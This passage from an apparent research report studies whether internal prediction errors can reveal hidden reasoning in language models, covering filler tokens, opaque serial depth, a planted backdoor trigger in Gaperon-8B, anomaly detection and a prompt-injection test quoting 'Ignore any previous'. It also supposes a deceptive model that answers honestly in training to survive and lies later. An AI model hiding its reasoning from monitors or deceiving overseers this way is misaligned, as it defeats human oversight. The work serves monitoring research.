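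One commenter objected that the estimate depends heavily on the invented zeros, since Astra might well solve some tasks that take people several hours. On this view, the data support only a horizon somewhere above 8 minutes. That is the safer reading, and dropping the benchmarks on which Astra's performance didn't vary gives a similar figure, 9.2 minutes. A direct comparison with GPT-5.5 is more reliable than either estimate. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from a new prompt that told Astra to answer from immediate recall, although the team doubts that this affected the analysis.

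Later models will probably do even better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that a base model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text before any fine-tuning) strongly predicts how well the finished model answers without a chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found the same link. If the link holds, developers will increase hidden reasoning by making models better at predicting text, whether they want to or not. UK AISI says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

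### Questions that need several steps

Questions in which each step depends on the previous step's result give a better idea of how much a model can reason in sequence. Another informal test from September 2026 gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, 24 prompts, mostly of this kind. Each model received every prompt at least 20 times, with instructions to answer immediately. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 responses per model.

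In one test, the models had to give the surname of a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. This requires identifying the grain, taking its first three letters and finding a physicist whose first name starts with them. Astra was right 100% of the time and Sol 0%. When the prompt described Japan by its flag and sake as that country's national drink, Astra was still right 100% of the time and Sol 5%.

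A series of related prompts shows the effect of lengthening the chain. Each prompt identifies a city whose airport is named after an inventor, then asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The prompts differ in how they identify the city.

| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
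| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the national capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, as one would expect if it works through the steps. If it had memorised the link between these questions and the answer, it would be less likely to fail on the longer ones. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 50 responses. The drop to 20% is less likely to be chance, even though that figure comes from only 20 responses. But each row's responses are all to one prompt, so they don't show how Astra would do on other questions of the same length.

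The author estimates that Astra can take at most roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The questions were largely made up for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. The author also warns that the test is unsystematic and has no error bars, that the tasks are unrealistic, and that Astra may have answered some questions without taking every step.

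Both models failed completely on a short cipher. Most of the questions that Astra missed would take someone who knew the relevant facts less than two minutes, far below its estimated time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. So that horizon doesn't mean that Astra can follow a chain of thought that would take a person that long. A task may take a person half an hour but need only a few steps in sequence, because many of its parts can be done in parallel.

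### Filler tokens

Models may also do more hidden reasoning when they have more text to process before answering, even if that text is meaningless. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems that they had to answer immediately, after seeing ten solved examples. It then repeated the test with the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted between each question and its answer. This filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the answer.

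The table gives accuracy without and with the filler for five of the models. The nested problems combine five to seven operations, and the multiplication problems use four-digit numbers.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
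| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let researchers insert text into the model's answer, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have distorted the result. They put the largest real gain at 13 points, which is small compared with what the models gain from a written chain of thought.

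*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a quick version of the same test. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on the competition mathematics problems by about 12 points. On a set of strategic questions with numerical answers, counting to 10 lowered its score by about 14 points.

Filler probably helps because every layer runs at every position, so 100 extra tokens give the model 100 more places to work out partial results, which attention can then collect at the position where the answer begins. This allows more parallel computation but doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence. Later positions can use a result from layer 20 of a filler position only in their higher layers, and because the filler is fixed, the model can't pass that result back to layer 1 through the text.

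The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B as it counted the variables in pieces of code. Lists of animals helped a lot as filler, and Fibonacci numbers helped a little. From layer 15 upwards, a linear probe predicted the correct answer better from the model's states over the animal names than from those over the Fibonacci numbers, which suggests that useful results build up in those states. But on multiplication without solved examples, filler helped even when the researchers blocked it from attending to anything earlier in the text, so the filler positions couldn't have been working on the problem. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention.

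In a secondary experiment, filler also helped a model follow an extra arithmetic rule without any working in the text.

A detector that uses only output probabilities would miss hidden reasoning done during filler text. After "55, 56, 57", the next token is obviously "58", so almost any predictor will match the model's probabilities there, whatever else the model's internal states contain. A detector would have to predict those states to have a chance of detecting the reasoning.

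### Opaque serial depth

All these tests depend on the questions and prompts researchers choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use the model's design to calculate a limit called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without a human-readable step.

To define it, they treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Since many circuits can compute the same function f, the definition uses the shallowest:

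depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a huge table listing the output for every possible input could make a very long computation look shallow. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth, measured this way, between readable points. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the measure covers the computation of a single token.

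A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output needs 9 steps in sequence, although it performs many more operations than that because many run in parallel. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add.

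The same method gives the limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. For a text of T tokens, the limit is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T for the 27-billion-parameter model. At the longest texts the models accept, these limits are the 4,490 and 11,662 operations mentioned earlier. Doubling the length of the text raises the limit by only 8 operations for the small model and 20 for the large one.

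Mixture-of-experts models probably score lower than dense models of similar size. The experts in a layer run in parallel, so adding more of them widens the layer without making the path through it much longer. An automatic calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture model has only 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so much of the difference comes from these particular designs rather than from the use of experts.

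These figures are upper limits, and a model may do far less reasoning than they allow. The calculator needs only a description of the architecture, so a Gemma model with random weights would get the same score as a trained one. Nobody knows the shallowest possible circuit for a real model, so the true depth could be lower than the calculated limit. A trained model may also use many of its layers to make small adjustments to its next-token prediction, as Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

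According to OpenAI, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra can do much more without a chain of thought than GPT-5.5, a far more recent model than GPT-4. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something besides depth, such as better use of the same layers.

### Which steps count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgement. In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a fixed rule with three main conditions. First, the model must have learned to produce the output at that point from human-understandable material, such as text or code. Second, the output must contain only tokens that got their meaning from that training. Third, the model must not have been modified to use those tokens as a code for something else, such as its own hidden states.

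Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, so it can help them decide what to build. But it does not reflect most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning made a model's chain of thought illegible, the tokens would still count as readable and the score would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using the rule alongside direct tests of monitoring and of reasoning without a chain of thought.

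An earlier version from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where most of them work, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ T + 17)

Width is the number of entries in each hidden state, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens scores 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the score. The totals aren't comparable with the Gemma figures above, because the two methods allow different elementary operations. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood Research found none that scored above 17,000. Depth has grown little in recent years.

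### Feeding hidden states back into the model

That could change quickly if developers let models reason in hidden states. In one method, called latent chain of thought, the model's last hidden state becomes its next input, with no token in between. Each unwritten step adds the depth of a full pass, so 1,000 steps would give the 60-layer model described above a depth of 5.16 million, about 300 times the highest score among the open models. If a model could also store hidden states in a lasting memory and build on them in later sessions, the depth would have no fixed limit.

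Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, are a milder change. They run the same layers several times before producing a token. Looping 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so a looped model need not be deeper than a conventional one, but it can add loops without adding parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained models that make more internal passes instead of writing more text, and that learn when to stop. Other researchers built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that improved when it ran more loops. A model with T loops can provably simulate T steps of written reasoning.

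Looping might help a model answer questions that need several facts, even when total depth stays the same. Suppose a model stores the name of Belgrade's airport in its early layers but only works out that the city is Belgrade in its later ones. An ordinary transformer has already passed the layers it needs by then, while a looped one runs them again with "Belgrade" in its hidden state. The write-up of the test with the airport questions suggests this as a possible reason for Astra's lead over Sol.

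This is still a guess, because OpenAI's design isn't public. Raschka, who writes explanations of AI research, treats the reports of recurrent depth that Kahn covered as rumour. Redwood Research says only that the public evidence is consistent with the idea that greater depth made Astra harder to monitor.

Most published methods for latent chain of thought do worse than written reasoning in models with more than about a billion parameters, and the gap has widened with model size. Recent work with looped transformers reports closing this gap. If that result holds for large models, developers will have a commercial reason to use such designs, because replacing many written tokens with hidden states can make answers cheaper to produce.

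## Whether high prediction error points to hidden reasoning

GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can take several reasoning steps without writing them down. A good warning signal would be high when a model does this and low otherwise, but in practice prediction error can be high or low in either case.

| | High prediction error | Low prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | A small transformer infers the rules of an unfamiliar automaton as it reads | A model answers a common type of two-step question, and the predictor has learned a shortcut to the answer |
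| No hidden reasoning | A model recalls a rare fact, fetches a name from four pages back, or can't choose between many plausible words | A model writes the numbers from 1 to 50 |

An overseer who sees a high error wants to know whether it comes from hidden reasoning. Suppose 5% of tokens involve hidden reasoning, and half of those tokens and 10% of all others have a high error. Then 2.5% of all tokens are reasoning tokens with a high error (top left cell) and 9.5% are other tokens with a high error (bottom left cell), so only 21% of high errors come from reasoning. If a better predictor cut the 10% to 2% and still made high errors on half of the reasoning tokens, that share would rise to 57%. High errors on tokens without hidden reasoning cause most of the difficulty, but reasoning tokens with a low error (top right cell) matter too because an overseer relying on high errors would miss them.

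### Reasoning that leaves the error low

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of its study of concepts inside Claude, gives a simple example of hidden reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens detects it in the model's intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", which shows that it uses the intermediate step. A predictor trained on enough similar text could learn to predict "8" directly from the mention of webs and legs, so its error would be low even though Claude took two steps.

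Reasoning may also be too small a part of the state to affect the score. The patterns identified by the Jacobian lens make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If "activity" roughly corresponds to variance, a predictor could miss all of these patterns and still explain over 90% of the variance. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts that models keep intermediate results in a working memory of this kind and calls the lens useful but limited.

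Scores based on output probabilities miss reasoning done during predictable filler text, such as counting to 100, but the hidden states can reveal it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and Mayrink Verdun (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 as they worked on problems during filler text. Swapping the stored keys and values at the filler positions between two problems also swapped the answers, so the answers depended on the computation done there. Their decoding method, which needs no training or known answers, recovered the intermediate values from the hidden states with 82% to 94% accuracy when a language model judged the candidates. At least on problems that split neatly into parts, reading the contents of the states may be more useful than measuring how predictable they are.

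### Recalling a fact takes several layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that models usually take several layers to recall a fact. This may make recall harder to distinguish from reasoning than if it took only one step. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", using 2,000 facts that each model knew. For each fact, they copied the states at the person's name from one layer into every higher layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was between layers 4 and 5 in Llama and around layer 8 in Qwen, although some facts took until layer 15 or 20.

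They then searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name. In the layers outside the set, they inserted states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed more than one layer, and these layers were often not consecutive. For 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they found a different set that also worked when they continued the search to the last layer. These alternative sets ended much later, around layers 14 and 18 on average. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models normally use them.

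So a predictor that starts at layer 2 may fail on a plain fact much as it would on a chain of inferences, because in both cases several nonlinear layers still have to run. Starting at layer 10 would avoid much of this error at the name. But the model still has to move "German" from the name to the end of the prompt, and a predictor that uses only the last position can't predict that. The depth at which the error appears also doesn't distinguish recall from reasoning if the same fact can become available at layer 5 or layer 14.

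### A planted trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces nearly all of a hidden mechanism in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. The model's developers planted a trigger in its training data. After three particular Latin words, the model switches from English to French 98.9% of the time.

The trigger works in three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the nine tokens of the Latin phrase into the last position, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, where almost nothing adds to it except attention at layer 17, whose contribution is unstable. In layers 17 to 26, linear probes that reliably recognise ordinary French classify the state as English. The feed-forward part of the last layer then turns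 the signal into French words and supplies about 63% of the total effect.

A lens trained on ordinary text and applied at layer 20 would probably predict an English word here, so its error should be very large at the first French token. Kulumba and colleagues didn't fit such a lens, but their probe results make this likely. The model has only recognised a fixed phrase and switched languages in response, so the large error would not be a sign of deliberation. The state at layer 20 would contain the information needed for the prediction, but the lens would not have learned from ordinary text how to interpret it. An anomaly detector might still usefully flag the error as a sign of unfamiliar activity.

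The evidence comes from one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French, but they found that the French direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The intervention results are more secure. Corrupting the last position at any layer they tested almost eliminated the switch to French.

### How much of an internal signal is just uncertainty

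Prediction error may rise simply because the model is uncertain what to write next. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes on middle-layer states to detect tokens the model would predict badly, and found that many internal signals have the same problem.

On the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.549 with next-token loss. The correlation fell to 0.282 when Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence, measured as the probability of its top token, and for the length of the state vector. Confidence accounted for nearly all of the drop. Adding the entropy of the output distribution as a third control reduced the correlation to 0.196. Across 13 models from six families, controlling for confidence and state length removed an average of 57.7% of the apparent signal.

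The method is partial correlation. With a single control z, the correlation between x and y that remains is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √( (1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²) )

Suppose prediction error has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of reasoning steps in a task, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with the model's uncertainty. Controlling for uncertainty reduces the correlation between prediction error and reasoning steps to (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02.

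The 57.7% figure doesn't apply directly to prediction error, because Carmichael's probes predict the loss on the next token, which is closely tied to confidence. It does show how much a result without controls can overstate the new information in an internal signal. The rest of his signal seems real, since part of it remained in GPT-2 even after he controlled for a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's state.

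Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then adding token probabilities, hidden states, and the separate updates from attention and feed-forward parts. On trivia questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for one version of Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 0.894 to 0.899 for Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, it made almost no difference. Hidden states helped most when the model was confident and wrong, which is encouraging for overseers because they can already see when a model is openly unsure. However, these classifiers detect wrong answers, and a wrong answer may involve no reasoning.

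### Controls for a fair test

A test of whether hidden reasoning raises prediction error therefore has to hold several other things constant:

- Next-token loss and output confidence, including the entropy of the distribution as well as the top probability.
- The size of the state. If one state is twice as long as another and the predictor misses both by the same proportion, the squared error is four times as large.
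- Token rarity. A predictor sees few examples of rare words in training, so it may do badly on them even when the model merely looks something up.
- The strength of the predictor. Researchers should compare copying, a linear map, and small networks of increasing depth, with and without access to earlier positions.
- The text itself. If a classifier that reads only the output can separate the two conditions, the internal signal may add nothing.

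Comparing predictors helps show whether high prediction error comes from missing information or from computation that is hard to imitate. It can't fully distinguish recall from reasoning, because recalling a rare fact can also take several layers.

Predictors also need enough training data. In a Qwen model whose states have 896 entries, Carmichael found that probes trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens gave consistent results that were too low, so repeating the measurement wouldn't have revealed the problem. Results also vary by model. After the controls, the correlation was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, so a negative result on one model doesn't rule out a signal in another.

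Researchers can also control for too much. A model working out an unfamiliar automaton is uncertain partly because it hasn't finished, so removing everything that correlates with uncertainty would remove part of the effect of reasoning. Researchers should report the result both with and without the controls or, better, design the experiment so that the model's confidence hardly varies.

Finally, the measure must be able to give different results for different problems. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 school mathematics problems and found that its "reasoning depth" was nearly the same on all of them, with more than 90% of the scores within a range of 0.01. But 40% of the score's weight goes to the share of layers whose states are longer than that problem's median, which is always about half. Another 30% goes to the share of layers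 where the change in length is in the top quarter, which is always about a quarter. Most of the score is therefore fixed by definition, so its constancy is weak evidence of how the model treats hard problems.

Sahoo and colleagues also report that 8.8% of responses were "silent failures", meaning confident wrong answers. They measured confidence by how similar the model's internal activity was in two separate runs, so the figure counts wrong answers with steady activations. Steady activity evidently doesn't guarantee a right answer, but the figure doesn't show how often the model silently reasoned its way to a mistake.

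### Two models that behave the same

Making the text identical is the cleanest way to control for it. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* proposes training two sets of models that appear to perform the same task, while only one set also computes something that leads to a later outcome. A detection method must then label an unfamiliar model before that outcome occurs. The post suggests that researchers might forbid tuning the method on labelled examples, because they may not have examples of the hidden reasoning that matters most.

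One way the post suggests making such models is to tell a chatbot to end every answer with a related animal fact. After explaining rainbows, for example, the chatbot might mention that butterflies see ultraviolet light. The post notes that the model could do all the work of choosing the fact at the fact's first token. The choice might also be a simple association. The knapsack problem, which a commenter suggested, is better because solving it can require comparing combinations of items.

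The commenter proposed ten items, which allow 1,024 possible selections. Many problems of that size can be solved by repeatedly taking the item with the most value per unit of weight. A probe could then appear to find a solution when the model had only compared ratios. The test should therefore include problems where this shortcut fails. Suppose the weight limit is 10, and the items are A (weight 6, value 9), B (weight 5, value 7) and C (weight 5, value 7). Taking A first, because it has the highest ratio, leaves no room for B or C and gives a total value of 9. The best choice is B and C, with a total value of 14.

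A decisive experiment could combine the two proposals as follows:

1. Each prompt contains a knapsack problem and a paragraph to copy. The model copies the paragraph and then writes "red" or "blue".
2. Researchers fine-tune one copy of an open model, the solver, to write "red" if item 3 belongs in the best selection.
3. They fine-tune a second copy, the comparer, to write "red" if item 3 is heavier than item 4. It also has to use the problem, but needs only one comparison.
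4. They test both models on prompts where the two rules give the same word, so that the entire visible output is the same.
5. For each model, they train the same range of predictors on ordinary text and on copying without a knapsack problem, and then measure the error with and without a problem in the prompt.

If E is the average prediction error on the copied paragraph and the final word, the quantity of interest is

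effect = (E_solver, problem − E_solver, no problem) − (E_comparer, problem − E_comparer, no problem)

Suppose the solver's error rises from 0.40 to 0.60 when the prompt includes a problem, and the comparer's rises from 0.41 to 0.52. The effect is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09. Subtracting each model's error without a problem removes general differences between the two models, and subtracting the comparer's increase removes the effect of reading the problem and carrying information forward.

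Researchers would first have to confirm that the solver solves the problem, and find the positions where it does so. High accuracy when the shortcut fails would be good evidence that it solves the problem. Swapping states between two runs, as Brauer and Mayrink Verdun did, would show which positions affect the final word. The positions matter because the solver might ignore the problem while copying and solve it only at the end. An average over the paragraph would then hide the effect.

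The hypothesis would gain strong support if the effect were positive in nearly every pair of models, grew with the number of items the solver had to consider, and remained when predictors were given earlier positions. Each pair needs its own training runs, because even thousands of tokens from one pair mostly show how those two models differ. If there were no effect, the measured differences would all have the same sign by chance one time in 16 with five pairs, and one time in 512 with ten.

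If the solver was clearly working out the answer but its prediction error rose no more than the comparer's, for every layer and predictor tested, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If the solver's error did rise more, but the difference disappeared when predictors could see earlier positions, that would suggest the extra error came from fetching information. A real but tiny difference would support the link between reasoning and prediction error, but not the use of prediction error as a warning signal.

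The solver may be hard to train. Baherwani and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-235B to use filler text, but neither gave a benefit that lasted into testing. If ten items are too many for a single pass, researchers could start with four, or with a chain of small sums.

Training a model on thousands of knapsack problems also gives it a practised routine, which may not resemble the reasoning it improvises in a new situation. In Anthropic's experiments, practised skills such as continuing a Spanish passage didn't depend on the patterns that multi-step reasoning needed. So a positive result on knapsack problems would need a follow-up in which the model gets the extra task only through its prompt.

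### Experiments that come close

Anthropic has already tried something like that follow-up. The researchers told Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at later layers. In another version, they told Claude to think about citrus fruits as it copied, and the lens showed "orange".

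An easy first version of the decisive experiment would be to measure prediction error on the copied words in these two conditions and in plain copying. The words and their probabilities would be nearly identical. If error rose equally for the arithmetic and the fruit, that would suggest it comes from keeping an idea active, whereas a larger rise for the arithmetic would suggest that the calculation adds to it. The sum isn't hidden reasoning as defined here, because it doesn't affect the output, but asking for the answer after the sentence would fix that. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models, so outside researchers could try this.

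A prompt that mentions arithmetic also differs from one that doesn't, so a difference in the model's states may reflect the instruction rather than any arithmetic the model does. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a forum post about Llama 3.2 3B, describes a way to check for this. The author prompted the model to reason in five different styles while producing similar-looking prose, and trained a classifier to identify the style from the model's internal activity. In a further test, the system prompt contained the instruction for the "Socratic" style, but the user asked for plain linear reasoning. The classifier could not distinguish these responses from ordinary linear ones, so it was apparently detecting what the model did rather than what it had been told.

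The same post shows why a text-only baseline is essential. The internal classifier identified Socratic responses about 65% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the text and 45% for a method based on word counts. But the word-count method did almost as well as the internal classifier when averaged over all five styles. The samples were small, with only 18 Socratic texts, so the gap for that style still needs to be replicated.

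*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses another kind of matched pair, a suspect model and a public model that the researchers assume is clean. The method uses hidden states from roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which need not include the trigger for the hidden behaviour. It is designed to detect planted behaviour of the kind Kulumba and colleagues traced, so a successful detection wouldn't by itself show that the suspect model was reasoning. A clean reference model would also help with the knapsack experiment by showing how much of the solver's error comes from fine-tuning alone.

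## Using internal prediction errors to flag unusual behaviour

It could be enough for an overseer to know that the model produced an output in an unusual way, and then to investigate. They may not need to know whether a high prediction error comes from reasoning. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, without anyone having to understand those reasons.

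### Normal and abnormal reasons

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there, but the predicted images can look the same if a robber tampers with the cameras or leaves a convincing fake.

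ARC suggests starting with cases where the owner is sure nobody tampered with anything, and finding an explanation of why the model predicts pictures of a diamond in those cases. The explanation is roughly that the cameras keep picking up light from an object that stays where it is. When a new prediction also shows the diamond, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the pictures match only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm.

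Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process an unusual input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. ARC hopes its approach could also catch a deceptive model that answers honestly during training because honesty helps it survive, and lies later when lying serves its goals. Its lies might look just like honest answers but would have different causes inside the model.

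Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "explanation". ARC has been trying to define it mathematically, and acknowledged in 2022 that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. ARC's later research overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan.

Experimental work mostly uses statistics in place of explanations. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a research programme that he and several collaborators were pursuing. The researcher has a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs that may contain anomalies. Nobody labels the anomalies in advance, because labels would make this an ordinary classification problem.

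Jenner's suggested test cases include backdoors (planted triggers that change a model's behaviour), AI systems that tamper with the measurements people use to judge them, and cases that arise without being planted. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story answers a question wrongly, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it expects the character not to know it.

Jenner concedes that test cases with known answers may all be poor stand-ins for real cases. For instance, a model with a backdoor has produced the bad behaviour many times in training, whereas a scheming model might produce it for the first time when it matters.

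### Alarms that predict activations

The proposal closest to this report's subject is to train a network to predict a model's activations on safe text, and to send a warning when its predictions are too far off. Another is to divide the model into parts, train a simpler network to imitate each part on safe text, and send a warning when the outputs of a part and its imitation disagree. Like any useful predictor, the imitation has to be less capable than the part it imitates.

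Jenner's post doesn't report a detector that predicts activations. Its closest suggestion is to use sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a state from a small number of learned features. A large reconstruction error could then flag unusual behaviour. However, the standard statistical detectors are more similar to prediction than they appear.

The most common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state h is from the average trusted state μ, allowing for how much trusted states normally vary:

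D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the state varies and which entries vary together. Suppose a state has only two entries. On trusted text, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The state (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1. The state (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9 because the two entries usually have the same sign, even though each value is equally ordinary on its own.

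Treating this as a prediction problem gives the same result. If the first entry is 2, the best linear prediction for the second is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In the state (2, −2), the second entry is 3.8 below that prediction, while the typical error on trusted text is only 0.44. The squared distance is the first entry squared, 2² = 4, plus the square of the error divided by the typical error, (3.8 / 0.44)² ≈ 76. The total is about 80, so the distance is about 8.9.

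The identity also holds for whole states at two layers, l and m:

D²(h_l and h_m together) = D²(h_l) + eᵀ Σ_e⁻¹ e

Here e is the error of the best linear prediction of h_m from h_l, and Σ_e is the covariance of that error on trusted text. A detector fitted to both layers at once therefore already includes the linear prediction error in its score. The two terms on the right roughly match ARC's distinction. D²(h_l) is large when the early state is unusual, and the error term is large when the layers in between process that state in an unusual way. However, a linear prediction can also fail on a strange input that the model handles normally.

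### Detecting injected instructions

Belrose and colleagues tested a detector built on the tuned lens, which reads a prediction of the final output from every layer. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added instruction to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the lens's log probability for each possible answer at each layer and combined these values into one list.

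They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the lists from normal prompts only, keeping injected prompts for the test. An isolation forest counts how many random splits of the data it takes to separate a point from the rest, and fewer splits suggest an outlier. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

For comparison, Belrose and colleagues did the same with the logit lens. They also applied a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which involves no lens, to the middle layer's hidden state. The table gives AUROCs. The results for both lenses use the local outlier factor.

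| Dataset | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
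| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With either outlier detector, the tuned lens detected the attack perfectly or almost perfectly on the first five datasets. Belrose and colleagues point out that detection was best where the attack worked best. This fits most of the datasets, but on MC TACO the tuned lens did poorly even though the attack nearly destroyed the model's performance.

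The results in the last column weaken the case for following predictions through the layers. The method that uses a single hidden state did at least as well as the tuned lens on every dataset except ARC-Challenge. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two would help, because the lens covers all the layers but reduces each one to a few numbers, while the other method uses all of one layer.

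The attack was also easy to spot because every injected prompt contained nearly the same sentence. A text search for "Ignore any previous" would presumably have scored 1.00 on all nine datasets. The result is still useful because it shows that a detector can flag an attack without earlier examples of it, which a text search can't do. But the model was only following a plain instruction, so the test involves no hidden reasoning.

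This detector flags unusual patterns of intermediate predictions, including predictions that settle unusually early, rather than measuring prediction error itself. If an injected instruction made the model settle on its answer by layer 10, the lens's error at layer 20 would be lower than normal. The detector could still flag the prompt, but an alarm that responds only to high error would miss it.

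### Alice and Bob

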